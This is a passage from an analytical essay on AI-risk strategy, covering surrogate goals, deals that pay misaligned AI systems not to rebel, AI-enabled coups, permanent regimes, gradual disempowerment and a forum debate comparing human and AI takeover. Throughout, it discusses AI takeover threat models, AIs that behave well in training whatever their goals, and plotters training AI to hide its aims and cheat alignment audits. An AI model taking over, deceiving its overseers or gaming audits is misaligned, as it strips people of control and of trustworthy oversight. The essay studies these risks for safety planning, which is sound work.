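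Preventing some of these outcomes does not require humans to stay in control. Finnveden suggests research on surrogate goals, which are meant to make threats less harmful. An AI adopts an extra goal that hardly affects its ordinary behaviour, so that anyone who wants to threaten it will target that goal instead of what it originally cared about. If they carry out the threat, they harm only the surrogate goal. If an AI that took over still cared somewhat about people, this could protect them from its enemies.

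For someone who gives special weight to preventing suffering, a small change in the chance of outcomes with a lot of suffering could matter more than a large change in the chance that some humans survive. But it is hard to know which changes help, because a trait that makes an AI keep people alive might prevent extinction in one case and prolong suffering in another.

### Harms that come before a takeover

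Some catastrophes could happen while humans are still in charge. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the danger of a human takeover to arrive before the danger of a takeover by misaligned AI, since AI can seize power more easily with help from people who already have some. The danger of engineered pandemics could also arrive earlier. A person who wants to cause one needs an AI that is good at biology and willing to help, and that AI could be much less capable than one that could defeat every government.

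Safeguards in an AI may not stop someone from using it to make a pandemic agent. Nielsen cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made a freely available model much more helpful for producing such agents. Some people have also been willing to attempt mass killing. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, some of whose leaders wanted to bring about the apocalypse, attempted several chemical and biological attacks in the 1990s, which killed dozens of people. Screening orders for synthetic DNA and controlling laboratory equipment could help prevent biological attacks, whatever later happens with superintelligence.

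A misaligned takeover would still reduce the value of these precautions. Suppose they prevent a pandemic that would have killed a billion people with an average of 40 years left to live. That would save 40 billion years of life. If a takeover kills everyone five years later, the precautions will have saved only five billion. The takeover would eliminate seven eighths of the benefit, but the remainder is still an enormous amount of good.

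Early harms matter less to someone who cares mainly about the far future. Five years are negligible next to the millions that might follow, so for them nearly all the value of preventing an early pandemic or coup still depends on avoiding a misaligned takeover afterwards. The more weight we give to people alive today, the more these harms count against the claim that preparation is worthless.

### Misalignment without takeover

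A misaligned AI can take over only if people build it, give it enough access or power, and fail to stop it in time. Suppose there is a 60% chance that developers build a dangerously misaligned AI and a two-thirds chance that such an AI takes over. The chance of takeover, p, is then 40%. If better security and government reduced the second probability to one half, p would fall to 30% without any improvement in alignment.

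MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest several measures that could have this effect. Governments could agree in advance on a sign that an intelligence explosion has begun, such as AI doing half the work of machine learning researchers, so that they do not delay acting because progress is gradual. They could let civil servants working on sensitive subjects use the best AI models, and pay enough to attract experts in information security. They could require tests for alignment and dangerous abilities before release, although this would probably need international agreement to avoid favouring countries without such rules. Machine learning researchers could refuse to work for companies that cross certain lines, but they would have to organise soon, because they will lose most of their influence once AI can do their jobs.

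People might also pay misaligned AI systems not to rebel. Imagine an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible and has a 50% chance of taking over the universe. If it values resources in direct proportion to their amount, people would have to offer it more than half the universe to make cooperation the better choice. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AI systems to care less and less about additional resources, so that much smaller offers would be enough. In one example, an AI with wealth of w dollars has a utility (a measure of how much it values its situation) of

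u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

This AI's utility never rises above 1, so it values the whole universe only slightly more than a few hundred dollars. If rebellion has a 50% chance of success and the AI thinks there is a 51% chance that people will keep their promise to pay, an offer of about $394 makes it cooperate. Spread over time, that is about 10 cents a day.

The training is technical work, but the payments depend on law and trust. In a February 2026 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, MacAskill points out that an AI cannot sue a company that breaks a contract with it. The AI may also suspect that the offer is a test, since developers control everything it sees. Giving AI systems rights to own property and make contracts could help make such deals enforceable, and some people support these rights for the AI systems' own sake.

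None of this is likely to restrain an AI that is almost certain it would win. Forethought acknowledges that such an AI would rebel, and instead hopes to make deals with earlier, weaker systems, which might accept payment to reveal that they are misaligned or to help align their successors. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* also focuses on AI systems that appear too early to have a good chance of taking over.

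Some of these measures could also raise p. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that AI systems with more rights would start from a stronger position if they tried to take over, and that concern for their welfare could rule out some methods of alignment and control.

A security programme designed to contain misaligned AI counts as alignment work in this comparison, since its main aim is to lower p. But work with another main purpose, such as protecting digital minds, may also lower p as a side effect. Hutchinson gives the example of protecting whistleblowers at AI companies, who could expose several kinds of danger.

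### How much a better misaligned future adds

The model in the previous section counted only preparation that raises v. A fuller version also includes preparation that lowers p by an amount r, or raises the value of misaligned futures by an amount d. For small changes,

gain from preparation = b × (1 − p) + r × (v − m) + p × d

The last term, p × d, is the value of backup plans and of work to prevent suffering after a takeover. Unlike the first term, it grows as a takeover becomes more likely.

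With the earlier figures (v = 0.5, m = 0 and p = 90%), a year of alignment work that lowers p by one percentage point gains 0.005. A year spent on backup plans gains 0.9 × d, where d is how much the work improves misaligned futures, as a fraction of the value of the best feasible future. It matches the alignment work if d is about 0.0056, or just over half a percent. The table gives the d needed at other values of p, in thousandths, under the same assumptions as before about preparation for aligned futures and the two versions of alignment work.

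| p | d needed to match preparation for aligned futures | d needed to match alignment, fixed effect | d needed to match alignment, logistic effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 50 | 18 |
| 50% | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 90% | 1.1 | 5.6 | 2.0 |
| 99% | 0.1 | 5.1 | 0.2 |

If the probability of an AI takeover, p, is 10%, backup plans need an implausibly large effect to compete with alignment work or preparation for aligned futures. At 99%, a very small effect is enough to beat preparation for aligned futures, and a slightly larger one is enough to beat alignment work, assuming the logistic curve, because neither achieves much when a takeover is nearly certain.

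Whether backup plans could reach even these low figures depends on how much survival without control is worth. If a future in which humans survive without control is worth 5% of the best feasible one, and a year of work on backup plans raises the chance of such a future by one percentage point, then d is 0.0005, or 0.5 in the table's units. At a p of 90%, that is too small to match any of the alternatives. At 99%, work on backup plans would do five times as much good as preparation for aligned futures and two and a half times as much as alignment work on the logistic curve, but only a tenth as much as alignment work with a fixed effect.

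If the survivors' future is instead worth a billionth of the best feasible one, the same work falls short by a factor of millions at every value of p in the table. Preventing suffering could still be enough, even if it saved no human lives. Suppose 1% of misaligned futures have a value of −0.5, as far below zero as an aligned future is above it. Work that turned a tenth of those into empty futures would also give a d of 0.0005.

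## What remains to be solved if AI is aligned?

If developers succeed in making superintelligent AI reliably do what its operators want, the operators could ask it to design vaccines, draft treaties and work out fairer taxes. They could also ask it to keep them in power, and an AI aligned only with their intentions would help them do so.

### How obedient AI could free rulers from other people

Anyone who seizes power illegally needs a lot of help. Soldiers have to follow orders, officials have to run the new regime, and workers have to keep producing the wealth that pays for it. Any of these people can refuse. Obedient AI could make them unnecessary, one group at a time:

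1. Drones and robots take over from soldiers and police. They attack protesters if the ruler tells them to, and they never change sides.
2. AI systems take over from officials, which leaves fewer people who could leak a plan, delay it or resign in protest.
3. AI does most of the work in the economy, so strikes lose their force. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that a state living mainly on taxes from AI profits would have little reason to give its citizens representation.
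4. AI searches surveillance data for people who are organising against the ruler.

After that, the ruler needs little besides control of the AI systems.

*Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025), a series of essays partly written with Moorhouse, describes several ways to get that control, drawing on an analysis of AI-enabled coups by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. A head of government could have military AI that is openly loyal to them. Somebody could build hidden loyalties into AI systems that other people then rely on. A small group could also have sole access to AI that is exceptionally good at strategy, hacking or designing weapons. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that the plotters might not need an existing army, because a leading company could build one from scratch if AI made industry grow fast enough.

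Whether other groups could use their own obedient AI to resist a coup depends on how far ahead the plotters are. In a toy model by MacAskill and Moorhouse, two economies follow the same path, one of them one unit of time ahead. Their size is e^(t²), so growth keeps speeding up. When the slower economy reaches t = 1, the leader is about 20 times as large, and at t = 2 it is about 150 times as large. With steady exponential growth (e^t), it would stay about 2.7 times as large. Coups therefore look most dangerous if growth accelerates sharply and one group is ahead when it does. Spreading data centres and chip production across several democracies, as MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend, would make such a lead less likely.

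Developers could build AI systems that obey the law and refuse to help with coups. Alignment research may show them how to make an AI follow these rules. But a company or government still has to adopt the rules, and the people with the authority to adopt them may be the ones the rules would restrain.

### How a regime could become permanent

Death, rivals and unforeseen events have limited how long any past ruler could control a society. MacAskill argues that advanced AI could weaken all three limits.

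Death would limit rulers less if they could live indefinitely or leave copies of themselves in charge. MacAskill imagines Stalin, in the 1950s, training an AI that closely imitates his personality and filling the Politburo, the army and the police with copies of it. Values could also outlast the people who first held them, because most new minds might be digital and their makers could choose what those minds want. A regime like this might not need surveillance, because nobody in it would want to rebel.

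A dominant power could preserve a set of laws by training an AI to understand a constitution, with the goal of enforcing it. The power would give the AI authority over the military and police systems, which would stop anyone from building rival systems not loyal to the constitution. It would also store copies of the AI in many places so that no single attack could destroy them all. As later AI systems learned and changed, the power could reload the original to check that they still followed their first instructions. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. The scheme works only if the AI is aligned with the constitution, so better alignment methods would make permanent regimes easier to set up, whether good or bad.

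Rivals would matter less if one country came to dominate the world, or if defending territory became much easier than attacking it. Surprises would also be rarer once AI could forecast most dangers and people had made most possible discoveries.

None of this has to be in place when a regime first takes power. MacAskill suggests that rulers who are secure for ten years could use that time to secure the next twenty, then the next forty, and so on, which he calls "lock-in escape velocity". A regime with a constant 1% chance of losing power each year would have about a 0.004% chance of lasting a thousand years. But if each stage lasted twice as long as the one before, and the regime had a 10% chance of falling in each, it would have a 12% chance of getting through 20 stages, or about 10 million years. If the risk also halved from one stage to the next, it would have an 81% chance of lasting for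 ever.

These figures are only illustrations, and no past regime has managed anything like this. But they show that a regime that is vulnerable at the start still has a good chance of lasting if its risk of falling keeps shrinking quickly.

### Losing influence while every AI obeys

People could also lose control through the slow handover to AI described earlier, without a coup. Kulveit and colleagues call this "gradual disempowerment". They use "alignment" more broadly than usual, so that an economy or a state is aligned if it gives people roughly what they want.

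On their account, economies and states have served people fairly well partly because they could not function without them. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70%. People can reliably buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas find it worthwhile to supply it, and the buyers have money mainly because they also do useful work. If AI did that work more cheaply, most people would lose their wages, and with them much of their influence over what the economy produces.

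A company that insisted on human approval for every decision would fall behind competitors that let AI decide. Even if each company's AI did exactly what the company wanted, the combined result could be an economy in which people have very little say. Governments might try to prevent this, but companies grown rich on AI could spend some of their wealth on changing policy and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues therefore conclude that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions would not be enough.

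People could stay rich through investments or state payments while controlling a shrinking share of resources. In a much worse outcome, AI systems could outbid people for land and energy until people cannot afford necessities.

If every AI obeys somebody, and the owners of AI companies still give the orders, the result looks more like a concentration of power than a loss of human control. Kulveit and colleagues reply that AI would work too fast, and on too large a scale, for its owners to supervise closely, and that some AI systems might effectively own themselves. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, questions their pace and identifies a common assumption in them, that technical progress continues without interruption while people steadily lose influence.

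Aligned AI could also help people notice the drift and agree on a response. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe AI diplomats that could negotiate using both sides' secrets, report only the final agreement and forget the rest. With this help, voters and governments might well be able to protect human influence, but they would have to act while they still had enough of it to enforce a decision.

### Which problems can wait

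MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that people should leave many problems to superintelligence. Nanotechnology (building things atom by atom) and technology for reshaping human preferences will probably arrive late, so they see limited value in preparing for them now, beyond having a few people develop expertise. But they give several conditions under which waiting is a mistake.

A problem may arise before AI can solve it. AI could be good enough at propaganda to damage public debate before it is good enough to advise governments on how to respond. A small group could use moderately capable AI to take over a country and then control the superintelligence that comes later, so nobody else could use that superintelligence to restore the old balance of power.

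The chance to deal with a problem sometimes comes well before the problem itself. Countries are setting norms for autonomous weapons now, and those norms could affect how large their drone armies become. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on outer space by around 2027. Those agreements could last a long time, since the last significant one has stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years.

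Institutions and people also take time to change, even with excellent advice. Treaties can take years to negotiate. Politicians and chief executives usually serve for years, so whoever holds office when an intelligence explosion starts may still be there when it ends. If these leaders know little about AI at the start, they may not have time to learn.

Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will reach superintelligence first. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the United States and China could each promise to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits if it gets there first. They think a country would prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's resources to a 20% chance of having everything.

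For example, suppose one power has an 80% chance of winning the race and the other 20%. Let each power's utility be the square root of its share of resources, so that the first tenth matters far more to it than the last.

| | Utility of the stronger power | Utility of the weaker power |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes everything (average) | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Guaranteed split of 80% and 20% | 0.89 | 0.45 |

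Both powers do better with the split. But once the stronger power has won, it gets a utility of 1 from keeping everything and 0.89 from honouring the deal, so it no longer has a selfish reason to share.

The deal has weaknesses even before the race is over. If a power values resources in direct proportion to their amount, perhaps because it wants to spread an ideology as widely as possible, the guaranteed split is no better for it than the race. Overconfidence could also prevent a deal. If both powers thought they had an 80% chance of winning, each would want at least 64% of the resources, and they can't both have that. The winner would also have to keep its promise despite being far stronger than anyone trying to enforce it. MacAskill and Moorhouse say only that such an agreement is possible in principle.

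The table shows roughly how they sort the challenges.

| Challenge | Reason to act early, if any |
|---|---|
| Takeovers, destructive technologies and damage to public reasoning | May arrive before superintelligence can help |
| Concentration of power | May arrive early, and the chance to prevent it may also close early |
| Competitive pressures, value lock-in, digital minds and space governance | Some chances to act may close early |
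| Nanotechnology and technology for reshaping preferences | Probably arrive late, so most of the work can wait |

Early work can also make people more likely to use AI's help when it comes. Procurement rules or worries about data security could keep the best models out of government at a crucial moment. Leaders might also ignore advice they dislike. Bentham's Bulldog, a blogger who works for Forethought, points out in *The Case For Trying To Make Good Futures Better* (2026) that nobody consulted moral philosophers before building the first factory farm. If a superintelligence told people that eating meat was terribly wrong, they might carry on eating it.

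### How far a surviving future could fall short

Some problems would remain after alignment, but it doesn't follow that they matter more than alignment. *Better Futures* argues that they do, on the grounds that most of the value humanity could lose is in futures where it survives.

MacAskill uses the model described earlier, which multiplies the chance of survival by the value of a surviving future. With the same illustrative figures, an 80% chance of survival and a surviving future worth 10% of the best, eliminating every risk to survival would add two percentage points to the expected value, while making every surviving future as good as possible would add 72. Raising the value of a surviving future from 10% to only 12.5% would add as much as eliminating all risk to survival. If humanity had a 99% chance of surviving and a surviving future was worth 1% of the best, the gain from making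 that future as good as possible would be almost 10,000 times the gain from making survival certain.

These results depend mostly on the low value given to a future in which humanity survives. A future worth 10% of the best feasible one could still be pleasant. A comment in *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* points out that today's world, even without its suffering, might achieve only a tiny fraction of what is possible.

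One reason for the low figure is that society may have to get many things right at once to achieve a very good future. Suppose there are ten moral questions, such as which digital minds deserve protection and how to use distant resources. If society got 80% of the available value on each and the scores multiplied, the result would be only 11% of the best possible. Bentham's Bulldog also argues from history that no society so far has come close to the best it could have been. Most had slavery, and modern ones keep huge numbers of animals in terrible conditions.

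But the multiplication could be misleading. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that multiplying factors between zero and one can never produce a negative total, although people could easily create futures that are worse than nothing. If so, preventing the worst futures in which humanity survives could matter more than the model suggests, and survival would be worth less.

Others expect that if humanity survives, the future will be either close to the best possible or nearly worthless. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has suggested that people with impartial aims should try to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), from Forethought, considers several arguments for expecting futures to divide so sharply into near-best and nearly worthless.

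One argument is that any reasonably good civilisation would keep improving until it was close to ideal. With aligned AI to advise them, people might work out what is right, and they would be so rich that even those who cared only a little about doing good could devote most of their resources to it. But a dictator who feared changing their mind might choose never to hear arguments about what is right. Others might spend vast wealth on temples to their god, or on trying to be richer than everyone else, which they could not all achieve however rich they became.

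A second argument is that value might have an upper limit. A world where a hundred billion people live happily and freely, without war or environmental damage, may already be close to that limit, since hardly anyone would accept a 99.9% risk of extinction for a 0.1% chance of something better. *Beyond Existential Risk* replies that badness does not seem to have a limit, since ten times as many people in agony seems about ten times as bad. If so, futures could still differ enormously in how bad they are.

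Someone who finds the upper limit on value plausible has good reason to set v, the value of an aligned future, close to 1, as long as terrible futures are very unlikely. They would then put more effort into preventing a misaligned takeover. Someone who thinks value grows in proportion to the resources spent well should probably set v much lower. No observation settles who is right, because they disagree about what makes a future valuable as well as about what is likely to happen.

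If the futures in which civilisation survives do not divide sharply into good and bad, a measure that improves the chance of survival can do harm overall. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives the example of a world government that would eliminate a 1% risk of extinction from bioweapons but make civilisation 5% less valuable at every later time. If survival without the world government is worth 1 and extinction is worth 0, creating the government lowers the expected value of the future from 0.99 to 0.95.

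### Do attempts to shape the far future wash out?

Hutchinson doubts that these problems matter as much as extinction, because it is extremely hard to affect the distant future predictably. Most actions stop making a difference within years or centuries, and many people have tried to change the world permanently and failed. Extinction looks like an exception because it is permanent. By this reasoning, a law against coups might help for a while, but preventing extinction would help for as long as humanity then survived.

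Hutchinson is unsure how much weight to give this intuition. If AI lets rulers live indefinitely, regimes might stop collapsing when a dictator dies. On the other hand, new technologies have often upset the balance of power, and advanced AI would bring many of them quickly. She also suspects that the world after superintelligence will be too different from ours for her sense of what lasts to be much of a guide.

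Extinction may be less of an exception than it seems. In a comment on Hutchinson's post, Ben Millwood points out that preventing extinction now has a huge long-term effect only if the risk later falls and stays low. If the risk stayed at 10% a century, saving humanity this century would give it about a thousand more years on average. People who expect the risk to fall often argue that once humanity settles space, no single disaster could reach every settlement. Millwood argues that settlement might preserve ideas and social structures for the same reason.

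Another civilisation might also replace humanity. MacAskill thinks there is a more than 50% chance that another species would develop technology if humans died out and most other mammals survived. If that did not happen, he thinks there is about a 50% chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe. If both chances are 50%, this part of the universe would stay empty in a quarter of cases. If the replacements were as good as humanity on average, preventing human extinction would be worth about 75% less.

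This leads MacAskill to a very different estimate from Hutchinson's. In another comment on her post, he gives a less than 1% chance that an event before 2100 will stop Earth's life from ever spreading to the stars, and a more than 50% chance that an event will meaningfully change the long-term value of civilisation. He gives a somewhat lower figure for the second estimate when counting only events whose effects people could predict.

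The objection also gives less support to alignment than it might appear to. Misaligned AI would probably spread to the stars too, so anyone who thinks an AI takeover would be bad in the long run must believe that a civilisation run by AI would be worse than one run by humans, and that the difference would last. MacAskill argues that someone who can make that judgment has no strong reason to refuse to judge whether a future dominated by one country would be better than one dominated by another. A defender of alignment could answer that human civilisations resemble one another far more than they resemble an AI civilisation. MacAskill replies that human futures probably still vary a great deal in value.

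Space settlement is the most concrete example of a lasting effect, and also the most speculative. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that accelerating 10 billion one-kilogram probes to 99% of the speed of light would take less energy than the Sun emits in a minute. They also think star systems are probably much easier to defend than to attack. If so, whoever reached a system first could keep it, and a small early advantage in power could decide who owns most of the reachable universe.

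Hutchinson replies that later, better probes might overtake the first ones. This is a stronger reply for distant galaxies than for nearby stars. A probe travelling at 99% of the speed of light would reach a star ten light-years away about five weeks after a light signal sent at the same time, so a faster probe would have to leave within about five weeks of the first to overtake it. For a galaxy a billion light-years away, ignoring the expansion of the universe, a faster probe could leave up to about ten million years later and still arrive first.

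Settlements might not keep their founders' values. A commenter on *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better* doubts that distant settlements could communicate often enough to keep their values from diverging. An AI that regularly checked itself against a stored original could limit this drift without any contact between settlements. Without such a system, the first settlers might still determine who owned each region, but not how its inhabitants lived.

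The model of the choice between alignment and preparation can include the chance that the effects of either wash out. In the earlier example with p at 10%, preparation did 1.8 times as much good as alignment work with a fixed effect, and five times as much on the logistic curve. If the effects of alignment work are certain to last, preparation does more good only if its effects have more than a 56% chance of lasting, or 20% on the logistic curve. Under the same assumption, when p is 50%, preparation does less good if there is any chance that its effects wash out. If both kinds of work are equally likely to wash out, the comparison does not change.

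### What people can change now

A problem may remain after alignment, and even determine most of the future's value, but people may be unable to do much about it today. Because of this doubt, MacAskill puts work on improving futures in which humanity survives only "in the same ballpark" as work on survival. He has not examined his suggested projects in detail and expects many of them to prove misguided or even harmful.

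If most future minds are digital, how we treat them could matter more than any other problem that remains once AI is aligned. But a well-meant rule about digital minds could go badly wrong. For example, MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that giving every copy of an AI one vote would hand power to whichever systems copied themselves fastest.

Preventing coups may be easier to start on, because almost everyone in a democracy can agree that no small group should seize the government, at least until it becomes clear which group could. Laws against AI-enabled coups could cover the period in which a permanent regime would first become possible, even if they lasted only a few decades.

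Bentham's Bulldog estimates that only around ten people work specifically on making the long-term future close to the best possible, and guesses that a serious research effort could raise the chance of such a future by a few percentage points. Because so few people work on this, there may be easy progress left to make, but there is hardly any past success to support the guess.

Some proposals try only to postpone decisions. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest a temporary agreement not to send settlement probes beyond the Solar System, and *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests that major treaties on digital rights and space should expire unless countries renew them. People can support such measures without knowing what the best future looks like, and the measures leave more time to consult superintelligent AI before deciding. They work only if every country able to launch probes agrees to wait, including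 the one that expects to get there first.

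## How preventing human power grabs affects the risk of AI takeover

Preventing a coup could raise or lower the risk of a takeover by misaligned AI. It could raise the risk if the coup would have ended a reckless race to build superintelligence, since the race might then continue. It could lower the risk by keeping in place safeguards that the plotters would have removed to get their way.

In 2025, researchers argued on the online forum LessWrong about how preventing human power grabs affects the risk of AI takeover. Tom Davidson had just posted *AI-enabled coups*, a summary of Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which he wrote with Finnveden and Hadshar. He considers these coups about as important as AI takeover and much more neglected. In a footnote, he adds that even if a human takeover were only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover, there would be a strong case for working to prevent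 coups because so few people do.

### Which takeover would be worse?

Davidson (2025), in *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover*, leans towards preferring an AI takeover to a human one, and doesn't think that a human takeover would be only a tenth as bad.

The argument starts by comparing an average person with an average AI model. Davidson finds current models more patient, honest and selfless than most people, and thinks their training explains why. Evolution rewarded people for being selfish whenever they could get away with it, whereas developers reward models for seeming kind and helpful. Developers can also monitor a model's behavior, and even its reasoning, far more closely than a society can monitor its members.

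But whoever takes over the world is unlikely to have average values. Davidson accepts that this selection could count against AI more than against humans, because we know much less about what future AI systems will value. Suppose we score values out of 100, and the scores of both AI systems and humans follow a bell curve. AI systems average 70 with a standard deviation of 40, and humans average 50 with a standard deviation of 15. If only those scoring below 40 would seize power, the AI systems that do so average about 17, compared with about 31 for the humans, even though AI systems have better values overall.

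Davidson thinks this view overstates the problem. Whether an AI seizes power depends mostly on whether it respects the law and lets people correct it, and less on what it would do with the power. A takeover would therefore be strong evidence that developers failed to teach the AI restraint, but weaker evidence that they failed to give it good values.

Selection also makes human takeover worse, because someone willing to take over the world is more likely than most people to be narcissistic, manipulative and callous, and might also be vengeful or sadistic. Davidson thinks an AI is less likely to be vengeful or sadistic. But a ruler with absolute power and enormous wealth would have less practical reason to hurt anyone. Davidson also expects an AI capable of taking over to avoid disastrous mistakes, such as mishandling threats, although a human ruler who followed AI advice could avoid them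 too.

Training may become less favourable than it has been. In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, a revised version of the essay, Davidson expects future models to spend much more of their training on tasks that a computer grades, such as programming. This could teach them to finish projects quickly and avoid anything the task doesn't require, and these habits would be poor guides to what to do with the universe. Davidson suggests training a programming model in a simulated company, with colleagues and customers, and sometimes grading how it treats them.

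Several readers of *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover* thought that Davidson was too optimistic about AI. Hubinger thinks the argument is right if alignment is easy and wrong if it is hard. The argument might hold if developers used only a little training on human feedback, but Hubinger expects them to rely much more on rewarding models for results. Davidson agreed that the difficulty of alignment affects the chance of an AI takeover, but asked whether it also affects how bad one would be. Hubinger replied that the harder alignment is, the more likely an AI is to have values that lead it to take over, and the worse those values are likely to be.

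Another reader argued that a capable AI would behave well in training regardless of its goals. If so, the kindness of current models is only weak evidence that a future AI that takes over would be kind.

Experiments on older models, which had nothing to gain or lose, don't settle this. A commenter cited one set of prisoner's dilemma games, in which each player gains by betraying the other. GPT-3.5 cooperated about 65% of the time, compared with 37% for people. In another experiment, groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents learned to cooperate, while groups of GPT-4o agents ended up betraying one another.

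Some readers also thought that a human ruler would be much less likely than an AI to cause extinction, because most of what people want, such as love and submission, involves other people. Others replied that AI companions might satisfy those wants, and that no human has ever had enough power to test the claim.

The comparison matters for alignment work too, because preventing an AI takeover could sometimes lead to a human dictatorship instead. But one commenter pointed out that a little more alignment work matters mainly when developers would otherwise have narrowly failed to align an AI. Such an AI might keep some human values, so the takeover that the work prevents would be better than the average AI takeover.

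### The 10% threshold

A commenter on Davidson's post about coups objected to the footnote. The commenter argued that a human takeover might be the best thing that could happen if it is only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover and also prevents an AI takeover by ending the race, in which case preventing coups would do harm.

To see where this argument gives a threshold, let a future without either takeover be worth 1. A human takeover loses 10% of that value, leaving 0.9, and an AI takeover loses all of it. Let p be the chance of an AI takeover if no human takeover comes first. Without a human takeover, the future is worth 1 − p on average. If human takeovers replace other outcomes in proportion to how likely those outcomes are, each replaces an average future worth 1 − p with one worth 0.9:

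change in value = 0.9 − (1 − p) = p − 0.1

Each percentage point added to the chance of a human takeover therefore changes the expected value by (p − 0.1) percentage points. If p is 30%, an extra point of human takeover adds 0.2 points. If p is 5%, it subtracts 0.05 points. The two effects balance when p is 10%, and the commenter thinks most people who have thought a lot about AI risk put p higher than that.

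This would defeat the argument from neglectedness, since a larger effect per person is no help if it makes the future worse.

The threshold is the share of value lost in a human takeover divided by the share lost in an AI takeover.

| Value lost in a human takeover | Value lost in an AI takeover | p above which a human takeover looks beneficial |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 10% |
| 50% | 100% | 50% |
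| 50% | 60% | 83% |
| 60% | 50% | None |

The last row matches Davidson's view that a human takeover might be worse than an AI takeover. If it is worse, a human takeover lowers the expected value even when an AI takeover would otherwise be certain.

Hubinger's point about alignment difficulty makes the commenter's argument stronger for people who are pessimistic about alignment. If alignment is hard, p is higher, and the threshold is lower because an AI takeover destroys more value. If alignment is easy, p is lower and the threshold may be higher. Two people who agree about how a dictator would behave could therefore disagree about whether to prevent coups because they disagree about how hard alignment is.

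All of this assumes that human takeovers displace other outcomes in proportion. The commenter stated that assumption, and Finnveden rejected it.

### Which futures would a coup replace?

Finnveden agrees that the risk of an AI takeover would be much lower after a successful coup, but doubts that the coup would cause much of the reduction. Someone staging a coup has to trust AI to seize power for them. They can't easily use other people to keep the AI in check, because most people would oppose the coup. A misaligned AI would then have an excellent opportunity to keep the power for itself. If it hands power to the plotter instead, alignment was probably going well, and an AI takeover was unlikely anyway.

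The effect of human takeovers therefore depends on s, the share of the outcomes they replace that would have been AI takeovers. With the same values as before, the change in value from a human takeover is s − 0.1 rather than p − 0.1. If p is 30% but successful coups happen mostly where AI is aligned, s could be well below 10%, and more human takeovers would make the future worse.

Failed coups also matter, because a plotter who trusts a misaligned AI could cause an AI takeover that would not otherwise have happened. Of 100 worlds where p is 30%, 30 would end in AI takeover and 70 in no takeover if there were no coup attempts, for a total value of 70. The table shows one way these worlds might turn out with one coup attempt in each.

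| State of the AI | Attempts | Without the coup attempt | With the coup attempt | Change in total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned with the plotter | 60 | No takeover | Human takeover | −6 |
| Misaligned, but people would have kept it in check | 10 | No takeover | AI takeover | −10 |
| Misaligned, but the plotter wins and ends the race in time | 3 | AI takeover | Human takeover | +2.7 |
| Misaligned, and takes over either way | 27 | AI takeover | AI takeover | 0 |

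Total value falls from 70 to 56.7, whereas under the commenter's assumptions 100 human takeovers would have raised it to 90. Only three of the 63 successful coups happen in place of an AI takeover, so s is about 5%. Most of the loss comes from the ten attempts that let a misaligned AI take over.

These numbers are invented, and different ones could reverse the result. The attempts would do more good than harm if the plotters prevented an AI takeover in at least 18 of the 30 worlds heading for one. That could happen if racing caused most of the risk and a coup reliably ended the race before dangerous AI arrived.

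### Does a successful coup show that alignment worked?

Another participant in the exchange disputed Finnveden's claim that the remaining risk would be much lower after a coup, for three reasons. A coup in one country would not stop reckless competition between countries. A misaligned AI that used a human ally to take over the United States might keep using that person while it gathered more power. And if almost everyone opposes coups, a successful one shows that people neglected obvious precautions, some of which would also have protected them from misaligned AI. Developers in such a world have probably failed at basic alignment work too.

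Finnveden replied that AI would already have to be very capable to make a coup possible. A country with a large lead could probably soon end the international race, and a leader who had staged a coup at home would probably be willing to do so. Finnveden accepted that this would not work if the race were close.

The second objection raises the question of what counts as an AI takeover. Suppose the new ruler appears to be in charge, but the AI will almost certainly discard them eventually. If we call this an AI takeover, Finnveden can still say that true human takeovers happen mainly where AI is aligned. If we call it a human takeover, then many human takeovers lead to AI takeover later. Finnveden notes that the practical conclusion is the same under either definition, because the coup has not prevented an AI takeover.

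The calculation can include this risk. If there is a 20% chance that AI later overthrows the ruler, a human takeover is worth 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72, so it improves on the futures it replaces only if more than 28% of them would have ended in AI takeover.

The third objection has a less obvious effect. If coups happen mostly in careless worlds, they displace more AI takeovers than Finnveden expects, which would favour the commenter's argument. But the new ruler of a careless world is also more likely to lose control of AI. If a coup doesn't change the risk of AI takeover, its only effect is to make the futures without an AI takeover 10% worse, however high that risk is.

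If an AI obeyed the plotter throughout a coup, that is some evidence that it is aligned, but how much depends on whether the AI could already have done better by rebelling. The evidence is strong if the AI handed over power when it could have defeated both the plotter and everyone else, and very weak if it still needed a human ally.

### What the chance of a coup does to safety

The possibility of a coup could affect the risk of AI takeover even if no coup happens, because people who know about it act differently. Davidson, replying to the same commenter, argues that work against human takeover does not usually raise the risk of AI takeover, and gives several reasons to expect it to lower that risk.

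If the leader of the AI race could end up ruling everyone else, developers and governments have more reason to hurry, both to gain that power and to avoid being ruled by a rival. Reliable protection against human takeover would weaken both motives and might make it easier for them to slow down.

A misaligned AI could also exploit ambitious people, increasing its own influence by helping them gain power. Davidson compares this to how the conquistadors gained power by playing local groups against one another. Institutions that stopped people from seizing power illegitimately would make this harder for an AI.

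People plotting to seize power could create danger just by preparing for it. To build an AI secretly loyal to them, they might train it to hide its aims from everyone else and to cheat on alignment audits. They might rush one company's AI into the military, or carry out an AI adviser's plans without understanding them or getting independent advice. Each of these steps would also help an AI with aims of its own.

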